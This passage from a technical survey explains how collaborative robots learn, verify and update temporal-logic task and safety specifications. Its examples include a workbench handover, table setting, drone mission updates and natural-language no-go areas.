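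All four criteria treat every violation as equally bad. Suppose there is a 5% probability that the worker wants the arm never to carry a blade over their forearm, and a 6% probability that they want the screws on the left. If the robot can't do both, a robot that minimizes regret will put the screws on the left, even though that means carrying the blade over the worker's forearm. Safety requirements like this one belong outside the belief, as hard constraints that the robot must meet however probable the competing requirements are.

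### Setting a table

To plan with a belief, a program tracks what each candidate formula still requires. If the screws arrive before the bracket, φ₁ is violated and φ₂ is satisfied, and both results are final for that run. The program combines these records into one automaton and gives a reward at the end according to the chosen criterion. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train a policy. The automaton can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, but overlapping formulas keep it smaller because many combinations, such as φ₃ satisfied and φ₂ violated, can't occur.

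Shah and colleagues tested the method on setting a dinner table with eight objects. A plate, a smaller plate and a bowl had to be stacked in that order, and the other five objects could be placed at any time, which allows 6,720 correct orders. The robot had inferred a belief over 25 formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true formula was only the fourth most probable. They trained a policy for each criterion except maximum coverage, using two risk levels, and ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation.

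| Criterion | Formulas used | Runs with a violation | Different orders produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, and the robot broke that constraint in about half of the runs, as expected if it ordered two objects at random. On a real arm, the policy based on this formula made mistakes in 8 of 20 runs, while the other three policies made none.

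At δ = 0.3, the robot planned with three formulas and left out the true one, which ranked fourth, but it still made only 13 mistakes in 20,000 runs. The three formulas together probably contained the necessary constraints. A robot can therefore behave correctly without identifying what the person wants, as long as it considers enough nearly correct guesses.

The minimum-regret policy was less flexible. It used fewer than a third of the correct orders because it also obeyed constraints that existed only in wrong formulas. This does no harm with cutlery, but at a bench where a part is sometimes missing, a robot that keeps to a sequence nobody asked for may wait needlessly.

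### Asking for a verdict

A robot can discover and drop imaginary constraints through interactive training, in which it carries out the task in a way that may or may not be right and asks the person whether the result is acceptable. Shah and colleagues let the robot choose the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50% under its current belief.

After the three demonstrations with the bracket and the screws, the robot at the bench assigns a probability of 89% to "bracket first" and 11% to "any order". Another run with the bracket first would be acceptable under both formulas, so the worker's verdict would not help the robot choose between them. A run with the screws first would be more informative, because only "any order" allows it. If the worker accepts this run and ε is 0.01, the probability of "any order" rises from 11% to 98%. If the worker rejects it, the probability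 of "bracket first" rises to over 99%.

In simulations, a robot had to visit certain places in an allowed order and avoid others. It began with two demonstrations and then received between one and six further examples, with 200 simulations for each number. Depending on the condition, these examples were verdicts on runs the robot had chosen because it was uncertain about them, verdicts on random runs, or more demonstrations. The robot's beliefs came closest to the true formula when it chose the runs itself. When it received only demonstrations, it ended up about as confident but less accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations led it to an overly strict formula.

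They then asked people to teach a real arm to set a table with five objects. The results cover 27 participants, 15 in the laboratory and 12 who operated the robot remotely during the pandemic. Each participant gave two demonstrations and three verdicts, then watched three test runs. The robot made no mistakes in the tests. The median similarity between the final belief and the true formula was 0.83, on a scale where 1 means they contain the same clauses.

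| Task | Participants | True formula most probable | Wrong by one clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place all five objects | 21 | 14 | 4 |
| Place two objects, with two optional and one forbidden | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The flawless test runs are weaker evidence than the table, because the robot planned with minimum regret and would also have passed with a belief that was too strict. Optional objects were harder to learn, perhaps because a demonstration cannot show that something is optional, but six participants are too few to be sure. The study also had no comparison group that gave only demonstrations.

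A robot that asks questions by acting learns the most when it does something it considers about as likely to be wrong as right. This does little harm when the robot is arranging cutlery, but it is unacceptable when the open question is how close the arm may come to the worker's face. The robot can instead ask such questions with a video or a simulation, or rely on a shield that blocks dangerous runs whatever the answer would be.

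### Finding a run on which two formulas disagree

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do without probabilities. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size, in a version of LTL for runs that end, and deletes all those that contradict a verdict it has received. It takes one of the smallest remaining formulas as its hypothesis and then repeats four steps:

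1. It picks another remaining formula as a rival.
2. It searches for a trace that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects.
3. If there is no such trace, the two formulas mean the same, and the program discards the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise it asks whether the trace is acceptable and deletes every formula that the answer contradicts. If that includes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.

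In one example, a service robot has to follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point, the program's hypothesis requires only that some delivery comes after each pickup. The program presents the user with a run in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The user can recognise that this run is bad without reading a formula, and rejecting it rules out the hypothesis.

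If the wanted formula is on the list and the program compares all rivals, it provably ends with an equivalent formula. Roy and Huang tested this on 36 formulas with a simulated teacher, five times each, and the program succeeded in all 180 trials. It needed an average of 16.2 verdicts when it could ask about any trace, and 12.5 in four simulated environments where it asked only about traces that could occur. Both averages include an initial sample of ten traces.

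The main obstacle is formula size, which Roy and Huang measure by counting operators and propositions. The stopping rule `G(hand ⇒ stopped)` has size 4 and the delivery rule has size 5. For the largest formulas in the test, with size 7, the program generated up to 5.1 million candidates and needed about 21 verdicts and 8 seconds. When it allowed for formulas of size 9, a single run generated 31.4 million candidates and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The three bench rules joined by "and" have size 15 and twice as many propositions, so the program would have to learn them one at a time. The worker would then have to judge each run by only one rule.

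Comparing only three rivals at a time saves some questions but loses the guarantee. Depending on the order of the rivals, between 64 and 100 of 100 runs succeeded with unrestricted traces, and between 40 and 64 of 80 in the environments. Random testing afterwards often missed the failures. Of 135 wrong results in the environments, 60 random test runs exposed 3, and 300 exposed 21. The wrong formulas that testing missed disagreed with the true one in at most 0.2% of random runs. Even such a low rate is a concern if the disagreement is about what the arm does when someone slips and falls towards it.

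The simulated teacher never made a mistake. If a real worker gets one verdict in twenty wrong, the chance that 16 verdicts are all correct is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. A single wrong verdict can permanently delete the wanted formula. In the Bayesian method, a formula that contradicts a verdict keeps the small weight ε and can recover, although Shah and colleagues also assume that verdicts are correct.

The program can also request hints, such as whether something required is missing from a run. Using hints to restrict the search reduced the number of verdicts by up to 16% when the hints were correct, but lowered the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74% when they were incorrect. When hints affected only the order in which the program compared formulas, incorrect ones did no harm. It is therefore safer to use a worker's offhand remark to decide which formulas to compare first than to rule formulas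 out.

### When the recording is wrong

A faulty sensor may misrecord a task that a worker demonstrated perfectly. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, assume that a recorded trace differs from the true one in at most k entries. Their program searches for a short formula that, for each recording, correctly classifies at least one trace within that distance. The formula may fail this condition for a small share of the recordings.

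The number of possible traces grows quickly with k. The compliant handover described at the beginning has seven steps and six propositions, so its record has 42 true-or-false entries. There are 43 possible traces when k = 1, 904 when k = 2, and 12,384 when k = 3.

Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. In four tests, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on in the next step. In three of them, the program returned `G(AC ⇒ occupied)`, which means that the air conditioning runs only while someone is there. This reverses the implication, and an air conditioner that never runs satisfies it. In six further tests with common formulas, the program's results were mostly closer to the true rule than those of an existing learner. The program did not recover the true rule exactly in any of the ten tests. For example, it returned "x is not true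 at the start" when the true rule was "x is never true".

The tolerance can also hide a real violation. If a demonstration shows a hand in the shared zone while the arm moves, changing a single entry makes the run comply with the stopping rule. The program can't distinguish a sensor failure from behaviour the worker considers acceptable. Setting k too high therefore produces rules that the worker does not follow, while setting it too low produces rules that reflect the sensor's mistakes.

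### Learning a task without learning to break a safety rule

A robot that generalises from demonstrations will accept runs that nobody has shown it, and some of these may be dangerous. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) rule out runs that break safety rules an engineer has written beforehand. They represent the task as an automaton with a probability on every transition. The automaton shows which sequences of events complete the task, and the probabilities show which of them the demonstrator prefers.

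The learning program first arranges the demonstrations in a tree. Each path from the root is one demonstration, and demonstrations that begin the same way share the first part of their path. The program then merges states that seem to play the same role. Merging lets it generalise beyond the demonstrations, but can also introduce unsafe runs.

Suppose the worker demonstrates `fetch, deliver` and `fetch, stop, go, deliver`, and the safety rule forbids the arm from delivering anything between `stop` and `go`. If the program merges the state after `fetch` with the state after `fetch, stop`, the merged state allows everything that followed either one. The learned task then includes `fetch, stop, deliver`, which breaks the rule even though both demonstrations obeyed it.

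Watanabe and colleagues avoid such merges with a second automaton that tracks the safety rule. In the example it has two states, "free" and "halted". The program labels each state of the tree with the safety automaton's state at that point, and merges two states only if their labels match. The state after `fetch` is free and the state after `fetch, stop` is halted, so they stay apart. The state after `fetch, stop, go` is free again, so the program may merge it with the state after `fetch`. The result is a sensible generalisation that allows the worker to say "stop" and "go" any number of times before the delivery.

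The proof that the learned task contains no unsafe run has two steps:

1. At the start, every path in the tree is a demonstration. If no demonstration breaks the rule, every path is also a path through the safety automaton.
2. A merge joins only states with the same label. From the same safety state, the same event always leads to the same next safety state, so every path through the merged automaton still corresponds to a path through the safety automaton.

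By induction, this remains true after any number of merges.

An engineer could instead learn the task first and delete the unsafe runs afterwards. That is equally safe but distorts the preferences, because the program has to redistribute the probability of the deleted transitions. Watanabe and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid where a robot must reach a charging station, avoid lava, and dry itself after crossing water. With five demonstrations and very permissive merging, an ordinary learner picked up only the requirement to reach the station. Deleting unsafe runs afterwards gave a safe automaton with 13 states. Restricting the merges gave a safe automaton with fewer states and probability errors about 22 times smaller.

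When run at a more cautious setting and without the safety rule, the same program also learned that the robot has to charge exactly one step after leaving the drying carpet, which was a coincidence in the demonstrations. The safety guarantee does not prevent such mistakes, because a robot that follows a mistaken rule may still be safe.

In one test, a robot arm and a human mixed cocktails side by side, with blocks in place of bottles, and the human could borrow bottles that the robot needed. From three demonstrations, the program learned to pour two ingredients in either order and a third at the end. A second program then treated the human as an opponent and computed strategies that finish the drink whatever the human does. This guarantee depends on assumptions that people are unlikely to meet in a real bar: the human never reaches for a bottle while the robot is holding one, never borrows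 the same bottle twice, and returns each bottle within two actions of the robot.

In this test, the formula for the safety rule allows an order that the rule is meant to forbid. Watanabe and colleagues describe the rule as never observing the third ingredient before the other two, and write it as `G(o₂ ⇒ X(¬o₀ ∧ ¬o₁))`, where `X` means "at the next step". The printed formula forbids the other ingredients only in the step immediately after the third one, so a robot could pour the third ingredient, pause for one step, then pour the others and still satisfy it. The learned task had the right order because of the demonstrations.

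The guarantee therefore covers the rule as written, and only for sequences of events that the robot detects correctly. It does not cover the arm's path between two events, or any danger the engineer left out of the rule. The guarantee also holds only if no demonstration breaks the rule, so someone has to check the recordings before training.

### Spoken instructions and when to ask about them

Many workers would rather tell the robot what they want than show it. Speech recognition turns the instruction into text, a language model translates the text into temporal logic, and a further step links the words for objects and events to propositions that the robot can detect. The translation often involves a choice that the speaker didn't notice. "Bring the bracket after the screws" has at least two readings:

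- `¬bracket U screws`: no bracket arrives before the screws.
- `G(screws ⇒ F bracket)`: every delivery of screws leads to a delivery of a bracket.

A robot that brings only the screws satisfies the first formula and violates the second. Roy and Huang describe a 2020 method by Gavran and colleagues that generates several formulas from a description and an example run, then asks the user about behaviours that satisfy some of the formulas and violate others. Answering these questions is easier for a worker than choosing between formulas.

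A robot that asks about every instruction would soon be switched off, so it needs some way to decide when to ask. The language model's own probabilities are a poor basis for this, because a model that is 90% sure may be right only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction, the technique that sets margins around predicted body positions, can correct for such overconfidence. It works as follows:

1. An engineer collects 99 instructions from workers, together with the formula that each worker meant.
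2. For each instruction, a program computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the right formula. High scores are bad.
3. For 90% coverage, the program sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. With n instructions and an error rate α, it takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every formula whose score is no higher than the threshold.
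5. If exactly one formula remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks which one the worker meant, and if none remains, it asks the worker to rephrase.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75, so the robot keeps every formula with a probability of at least 25%. If the language model gives the two readings of the bracket instruction 55% and 35%, the robot keeps both and asks. If it gives one reading 80%, the robot acts without asking.

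The coverage guarantee is that the set contains the right formula with a probability of at least 90%. It holds if the new instruction comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any position among the 100 scores. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 lowest. The guarantee does not depend on how good the language model is, but a bad model produces larger sets and more questions.

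The guarantee is an average, which limits it in three ways. It averages over possible collections of 99 instructions, and the coverage with one particular collection usually lies between 84% and 95%. It averages over workers, so nine of them might get 93% while the tenth, who has a strong accent, gets 63%. And it averages over instructions that lead the robot to ask a question and instructions that do not. If the robot asks about 60 of 100 instructions and acts at once on the other 40, all ten errors could fall among those 40, and the robot would be wrong in a quarter of the cases where it acts without asking.

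Misses also accumulate over a shift. At 90% coverage, a robot that receives 40 instructions will have four misses on average. To have a 90% chance of no misses, it would need about 99.7% coverage for each instruction, which requires several hundred recorded instructions and will lead the robot to ask many more questions.

Above all, new instructions have to resemble the recorded ones. Several ordinary changes break this condition:

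- The plant starts to build a different machine, and workers use new names for parts.
- A new worker phrases things differently.
- The engineer collected typed instructions, but the robot now hears speech over the noise of a compressor.
- Someone updates the language model without computing the threshold again.
- Workers notice that the robot copes well and shorten "Bring me the long bracket when I've finished" to "Next one".

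The last change is hard to avoid because the robot's own success causes it. A rise in the number of questions the robot asks can be a warning, but not a reliable one, because a language model may assign high confidence to a wrong translation, and the robot then asks nothing.

### When the right formula is not on the list

All of these methods choose from a set of formulas fixed beforehand, which may not include what the person wants. The planning method for uncertain specifications accepts only formulas that combine a part that a finite run can refute with a part that a finite run can confirm. No finite run can refute or confirm the delivery rule, `G(request ⇒ F delivery)`, so the method cannot plan with any belief that includes it, even if the worker wants exactly this rule. The method would accept a version with a sixty-second deadline.

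A robot may then become confident in a wrong explanation, as with the cup of coffee and the laptop. An engineer can catch some of these cases by monitoring the weights themselves and raising an alarm when even the best candidate has a weight of ε. At the bench, the alarm would be raised if the worker demonstrated a layout with the bracket and no screws, because both "any order" and "bracket first" require screws.

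Roy and Huang's method makes some failures more obvious. If the verdicts contradict every formula of a given size, the program tries larger ones, and it reports failure if none of those fit either. But the program will not reject a wrong formula that agrees with all the verdicts so far, and it may stop searching once it finds one.

Sometimes the list lacks a proposition rather than a formula. If the worker cares which way a blade points and no proposition records it, two handovers can have identical traces while the worker accepts one and rejects the other. No formula over the existing propositions can fit both verdicts. Such a contradiction means either that the traces are missing something relevant or that the worker has made a mistake or changed their mind. A robot can look for these contradictions by repeating a run the worker has accepted, with changes that its propositions don't record.

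An engineer can get a guarantee that does not depend on the list by fixing the chosen formula after learning and comparing it with the worker's verdicts on new, randomly selected runs. As with the 299 handovers, an unbroken series of successes limits the error rate. If the formula agrees with 60 verdicts in a row, it disagrees with the worker on at most 5% of such runs, with 95% confidence. Roy and Huang prove such a bound for any formula that is fixed before the test, however the program found it. For the guarantee to hold in the robot's real work, the test runs have to resemble that work, which random runs in a simulator may not, and the worker has to want the same thing afterwards as during the test.

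## Specifications that change while the robot learns and works

Sixty matching verdicts show that a learned formula fits what a worker wanted during the test. A few months later, the worker may reach into the shared zone faster or prefer a different layout, or an engineer may have tightened a rule. Tumova and colleagues describe handling such changes without losing provable guarantees as a central open challenge for synthesis.

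### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example at the bench | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Nobody had decided whether the robot speaks before it lets go of a part. The engineer decides that it does. | An open question. Everything already settled stays as it was. |
| Revision | The engineer raises the minimum distance from a busy worker from 0.5 m to 0.8 m. | A settled rule |
| Drift | The worker gets used to the arm and reaches in at 1.6 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s. | An assumption about the person |
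| Changed wish | The worker used to want the bracket before the screws and now wants the screws first. | The match between the specification and the requirement |

Refinements and revisions are edits to the written specification, so the engineer knows when they happened. Drift and changes in what the worker wants do not alter it. Verification cannot detect a change in what the worker wants, because the robot still complies with the written formula.

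Drift and changed wishes can also look the same on a trace. Suppose the worker begins to leave each offered part in the gripper for fifteen seconds. If the worker is tired, the assumption that people take a part within eight seconds is no longer true, and the engineer should change it. If the worker wants parts later, the engineer should change the delivery rule. If the robot treats tiredness as a wish for later delivery, it will deliver later and slow the worker down further. Asking the worker is usually the quickest way to find out which explanation is right.

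A specification may also need revising because people have lost trust in the robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that a loss of trust may require new behaviour even from a perfectly safe system, and that a necessary change can itself reduce trust. For example, workers who have seen an arm hand over parts quickly for a year may suspect a fault when it starts to hesitate.

### Which guarantees carry over

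Suppose an engineer has proved the guarantee M ∩ A ⊆ S for a model M, assumptions A and specification S, and then replaces S with S′ without changing M or A.

1. If every trace in S is also in S′, then M ∩ A ⊆ S ⊆ S′, and the old proof covers the new specification.
2. If some trace is in S but not in S′, the old result doesn't rule out that the robot produces this trace.

A proof that the robot meets the old specification also covers the new one exactly when the old specification implies the new one. Otherwise, the robot may still meet the new specification, but the engineer needs a further argument to show it.

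| Change | Before | After | Does the old proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rule | At least 0.5 m from a busy worker | At least 0.8 m | No. The arm may stay at 0.6 m. |
| Looser rule | Delivery within 60 s | Delivery within 90 s | Yes |
| Weaker assumption | Hands move at up to 1 m/s | Hands move at up to 2 m/s | No. A hand can cross the 30 cm strip in 0.15 s, and the arm needs 0.2 s to stop. |
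| Stronger assumption | Hands move at up to 1 m/s | Hands move at up to 0.8 m/s | Yes, but the guarantee covers fewer runs. |

A change to the specification is not justified just because the old proof still holds. If the engineer lowers the minimum distance from 0.8 m to 0.5 m, the old proof fully covers the new rule, but the new rule lets the robot come 30 cm closer to the worker.

A proof often shows more than the rule required. If the engineer's calculation showed that the arm never comes within 0.9 m of a busy worker, it also covers the stricter limit of 0.8 m. It is therefore worth recording the strongest result as well as the rule that prompted it.

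The same reasoning works for probabilities. If a run satisfies the old specification with a probability of at least 0.99, it satisfies anything that specification implies with at least that probability. If the engineer adds a rule and shows that the same controller satisfies it with a probability of 0.99, both hold with a probability of at least 0.98, because at worst the two failure probabilities add up to 0.02. With ten such requirements, counting the old specification, the bound falls to 0.90.

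When the robot learns, M changes. A proof about a shield can still hold after this change, because its model lets the policy propose any action. M then contains the traces of every policy, including the retrained one.

A tool can test whether one LTL formula implies another by searching for a run that satisfies the first and violates the second. The engineer can show any such run to the people concerned. This is more informative than comparing the text of the two versions. Programmers compare code that way, but Abeywickrama and colleagues think this is unlikely to suffice for specifications. For example, the engineer might replace `G(hand ⇒ stopped)` with `G(hand ∧ near ⇒ stopped)`, where `near` means that the arm is close to the shared zone. The new formula is looser, although it is longer and looks more demanding, because it permits a run in which the arm keeps moving at the rack while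 a hand is in the zone.

### The moment of change

Even when engineers have proved that suitable controllers satisfy the old and new specifications, the robot still has to switch from one specification to the other. Let d be the distance in metres between the arm and the worker. The old rule is `G(busy ⇒ d ≥ 0.5)` and the new one is `G(busy ⇒ d ≥ 0.8)`. When the engineer changes the rule, the arm is waiting with a bracket 0.6 m from the worker, who asked for it 50 seconds ago and has since turned away to tighten a bolt. The robot must deliver the bracket within 60 seconds of the request.

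If the new rule applies immediately, the robot violates it immediately, and no controller could prevent this. If the old rule ends now and the new one begins once the arm has reached 0.8 m, neither rule applies in between, so the arm could swing past the worker's face on its way out and still comply with both. If the old rule applies until the new one can begin, the arm has to retreat by 0.2 m, which takes 0.8 seconds at 0.25 m/s. This is the best option, but the retreat takes longer if the worker leans towards the arm.

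Neither distance rule determines which of these happens, so the engineer needs a separate transition requirement, a condition on the period of change. Here it could be that the distance never falls below 0.5 m, the arm doesn't move towards the worker, and the new rule applies within two seconds. The two-second limit needs an assumption about how fast the worker might lean in.

The engineer also has to decide what happens to the pending request. The robot could cancel it, keep the old deadline and deliver within ten seconds, or start a new 60-second period, in which case the worker may wait 110 seconds in all. If nobody decides, a new controller that starts with an empty memory will cancel the request and still comply with the delivery rule from then on, because it has no record of the request.

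Tumova and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which preparing for changes can make a robot inefficient, but only reacting to them may leave it with no compliant solution. The arm, for example, would have had to stay 0.8 m away at all times to be ready for the stricter rule.

### Dynamic controller update

In *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020), Leandro Nahabedian and colleagues treated the switch to a new specification as a synthesis problem. An earlier version, *Assured and correct dynamic update of controllers*, covers changes to the assumptions, the requirements or the robot's interface. In *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021), Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel extended the method to liveness properties and tried it on drones.

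The method adds four events to the model:

- `hotSwap`: the new controller replaces the old one.
- `stopOld`: the robot no longer guarantees the old specification.
- `startNew`: the robot guarantees the new specification from here on.
- `reconfig`: the robot's software or its model of the surroundings changes, for example because it loads a module for a new gripper.

The new controller chooses when the last three happen. It has to satisfy four conditions, where `W` is the weak "until" and Θ is the transition requirement:

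1. `old_safety W stopOld`: the old safety rules hold until the robot declares that they have ended.
2. Θ holds.
3. `G(startNew ⇒ new)`: the new specification holds from its declared start.
4. `G(hotSwap ⇒ (F stopOld ∧ F reconfig ∧ F startNew))`: the change eventually happens.

Without the fourth condition, a controller could comply by following the old rules forever. The standard transition requirement, `G(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted)`, means at least one of the two specifications applies at every moment. At the bench, the arm therefore keeps to the 0.5 m limit as it retreats to 0.8 m, then starts the new rule, and only then stops the old one.

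The first condition covers only the safety part of the old specification. Zudaire and colleagues left out the liveness part because otherwise a robot could never abandon a delivery it had begun. Pending requests therefore lapse by default. A user who wants to keep them can add `(request ⇒ F delivery) W stopOld` to Θ. The robot must then answer every request made before the old specification ends, though it may make the delivery afterwards.

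The robot keeps working while the new controller is being computed, so the controller must suit any state the robot may have reached by the time it is ready. In one of the paper's examples, a drone is flying to place C with packages 1 and 3 when its delivery mission changes. If the computation finishes before the drone arrives, the drone has to keep both packages, because the new mission forbids dropping them at C. If the computation finishes later, the drone has already dropped them and is carrying package 2. The same controller handles both cases, and a function computed along with it selects the right starting state.

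The controller can also delay the change. When the new mission forbids carrying three packages at once, the drone drops packages 1 and 3 and picks up package 2 under the old mission before switching to the new one.

Sometimes no state satisfies both the old and new specifications. In another example, a drone patrols one side of an area and must stay out of the other side, where people or other vehicles may be working. The new mission swaps the sides. Wherever the drone is, it violates one of the two rules, so the standard transition requirement has no solution. Dropping the requirement would allow the drone to do anything between `stopOld` and `startNew`. Zudaire and colleagues instead restrict the drone to two cells at the bottom edge until the new mission starts.

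They tested four changes, two on a real quadcopter and two in simulation.

| Old mission → new mission | Places in the model | Time to compute the first controller | Time to compute the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol two areas → patrol two others (real) | 163 | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Map a region → map half of it (simulated) | 1,251 | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Look out for fire → inspect one area and return (simulated) | 1,834 | 0.3 s | 36.8 s |
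| Patrol at high altitude → search for red objects at low altitude (real) | 48 | 0.4 s | 15 s |

The transition requirement determines how well people are protected during the change. For the real patrol flight, the researchers forbade only two local obstacles during the transition. The drone ended the old mission inside the new no-fly zone and started the new mission after leaving it. Between the two missions, the formulas would also have allowed it to cross the old no-fly zone. In the fire example, the drone made a full turn on the spot before it loaded its new software, because no requirement forbade this. The turn is harmless at an altitude of 70 metres, but a robot arm making the same turn with a casting in its gripper could injure the worker.

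### Repairing a specification that no controller can satisfy

A revision can also produce a specification that the robot cannot satisfy from any starting state. Suppose the engineer forgets the word `busy` and writes `G(d ≥ 0.8)`. A robot that always stays at least 0.8 m away can never put a part into the worker's hand, so the distance rule and the delivery rule are unrealisable together.

Minimal revision repairs a specification by removing or weakening as little of it as possible. Georgios Fainekos studied how to revise temporal-logic specifications for robot motion planning in 2011. He and Kangjin Kim later showed that finding the smallest set of constraints to remove is computationally hard. An ordinary shortest-path search adds up the weight of each step, but here a removed constraint adds to the total only once, however often the plan breaks it. The best way to reach an intermediate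 state therefore depends on which constraints the rest of the plan will break.

The smallest revision may be a bad one. Suppose a worker often rests a hand in the shared zone and the robot has two plans for delivering parts:

- Plan A moves the arm past the hand three times, so it breaks only the stopping rule.
- Plan B interrupts the worker's conversation to ask for space and delivers ten seconds late, so it breaks a courtesy rule and the deadline.

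A program that compares plans by the number of rules they remove chooses plan A, which deletes the stopping rule. The engineer can give the rules different weights, but excluding the stopping rule from repair is safer.

The number of changes can also be the wrong measure when all of them are harmless, as in the mapping mission that Zudaire and colleagues shortened. In their scenario, the battery drains too fast for the plane to cover the whole region, so the user halves it to get one connected area that the plane maps completely. A program that only minimised the number of unvisited places might leave holes all over the map.

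Adam Pacheck and Hadas Kress-Gazit instead keep the task the same and change the robot's skills. A skill is a movement with known starting conditions and results, such as pushing a part to the left side of a table. Their method searches for changes to the skills that would make the task possible, then tests whether the robot can physically perform the changed skills. If it cannot, the method excludes that option and continues searching. They demonstrated the method on a two-armed robot and a wheeled one.

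At the bench, the robot might learn to put the bracket on a sloping tray, so that it slides to the worker from 0.8 m away. Both rules still hold as written, so nobody loses any protection they specified. But a new skill can bring new hazards. A heavy casting sliding down the tray may crush a finger, and the distance rule does not cover parts that the arm has released.

### Changing a shield or a monitor in time

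When a worker says, "Keep away from my left hand," an update that takes 37 seconds to compute is too slow. Engineers can shorten the delay by doing most of the computation in advance.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes a shield for rules that may change at any time. The method prepares one shield for each basic rule and combines the relevant ones when the rules change. Preparing a shield for every combination of rules is impractical because each additional rule doubles the number of combinations, and computing each new shield from scratch while the robot works may take too long.

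The combined shield initially allows only the actions that every individual shield allows, which may leave the robot with no action. Suppose the arm is moving too fast to stop and can only swerve left or right. If the shield for the worker's hand allows only right and the shield for the worker's head allows only left, no action remains. The program therefore removes this state and works backwards from it, as in the construction of a single shield. The result provably permits exactly the behaviour that is safe under both rules. However, if the arm is already in a removed state when the shields are combined, no combination of them can help.

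Monitors are easier to update. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) compares two ways of changing a monitor's rule, such as its time limit. Adapting the running monitor took 1.01 milliseconds on average, while deleting it and creating a new one took 5.11 milliseconds. Either is fast enough for a robot arm. The more important difference at the bench is that a new monitor has no record of the request from 50 seconds ago unless the engineer transfers it.

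### Safety constraints in ordinary words

The people who notice a new hazard often can't write formulas. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person can tell a wheeled robot, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape." The robot's ordinary map shows walls and furniture, but not that a flat rug is expensive or that someone is exercising on a mat.

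The robot keeps a failure set F, which contains all the states it must avoid. When it receives an instruction, it goes through these steps:

1. A vision-language model finds the described object in the camera image and draws a box around it.
2. The robot uses its depth camera to project the box onto the floor.
3. It adds the resulting area to the failure set: F_new = F_old ∪ area.
4. It computes which states are now doomed, meaning that the robot could be forced into F from there even if it steered as well as possible.
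5. A safety filter lets the ordinary planner drive unless the robot is about to enter a doomed state, and otherwise steers it away.

The fourth step uses reachability analysis, but calculates backwards from the danger instead of forwards from the robot. The program represents the result as a value function V, which is negative in states from which the robot can no longer avoid the danger. It starts each update from the previous V because a new no-go area usually changes V only near that area.

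| Robot | Exercise area (simulated) | Rug (simulated) | Caution tape (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the ordinary map | Entered the area | Drove over the rug | Crossed the taped area; arrived after 17.6 s |
| Planner that also received the instruction | Collided | Drove over the rug | Collided |
| The same planner with the safety filter | Avoided the area | Avoided the rug | Avoided the area; arrived after 26.2 s |

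The filter was in control 24% of the time in the exercise room, 62% in the hallway with the rug and 29% in the real test. Merely giving a planner a new constraint can therefore make it perform worse. The simulated planner that collided in the exercise room had the correct instruction but could not find a feasible way around.

The guarantee depends on when the instruction arrives. Santos and colleagues gave it after 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and the update took 3 seconds. At 12 seconds it came too late for the robot to avoid the area completely, although the filter still steered it out as fast as possible. A new no-go area makes the rules stricter, so the old set of safe states may include some from which the robot can no longer avoid that area, and the robot relies on the old set until the update is finished. The simulated robot could travel up to 3 metres in that time, and its model did not allow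 it to stop. The real robot could stop, so an engineer could make it wait until the new filter is ready.

The person's wording also affected how large an area the robot marked. When the person said "floormat and weights", the robot marked an area 0.83 times the true size. When they said "exercise station", it marked 4.04 times the true size, covering most of the room. The filter protects only the marked area, so in the first case part of the mat was unprotected even if the reachability calculation was perfect. Santos and colleagues recommend calibrating the vision-language model before claiming an assurance for the whole system.

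The robot and the person are not expected to touch, so a handover robot would need a more detailed failure set. The update formula only adds areas, so the robot cannot make the area available again if the person says that the exercise session is over.

### When the worker changes their mind

People may change their goal without saying so. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that detects such a change from a person's actions and works out which earlier actions still matter.

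Suppose a worker can build either a pump, which needs a bracket, a cover and a seal, or a fan, which needs a bracket, a motor and a belt. The worker fetches a bracket, then a cover, then a motor. Neither machine needs all three, so the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then drops earlier actions, starting with the least general, until the remaining ones and the latest action fit a new goal. Only the pump needs a cover, but both machines need a bracket, so the robot drops the cover. It keeps the bracket and the motor, and infers that the worker is now building a fan.

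The actual method keeps up to three such histories, because several may be plausible. For each one, it looks three steps ahead and chooses a robot action useful for many of the remaining goals. Since nobody repeats an action in this task, the robot gradually takes over the general steps and leaves the person with the ones that reveal more about their goal. At the bench, it would fetch the bracket itself and wait to see whether the worker picks up a cover or a motor.

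Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in simulated cooking with 30 recipes, which gives 870 pairs of an original and a new goal. A session without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average. They mainly compared their method with a Bayesian one that allows for changing goals but has a short memory. Their method settled on the right goal sooner and was correct more often when the simulated person switched recipes, but the two methods settled at about the same point when the person kept to one recipe.

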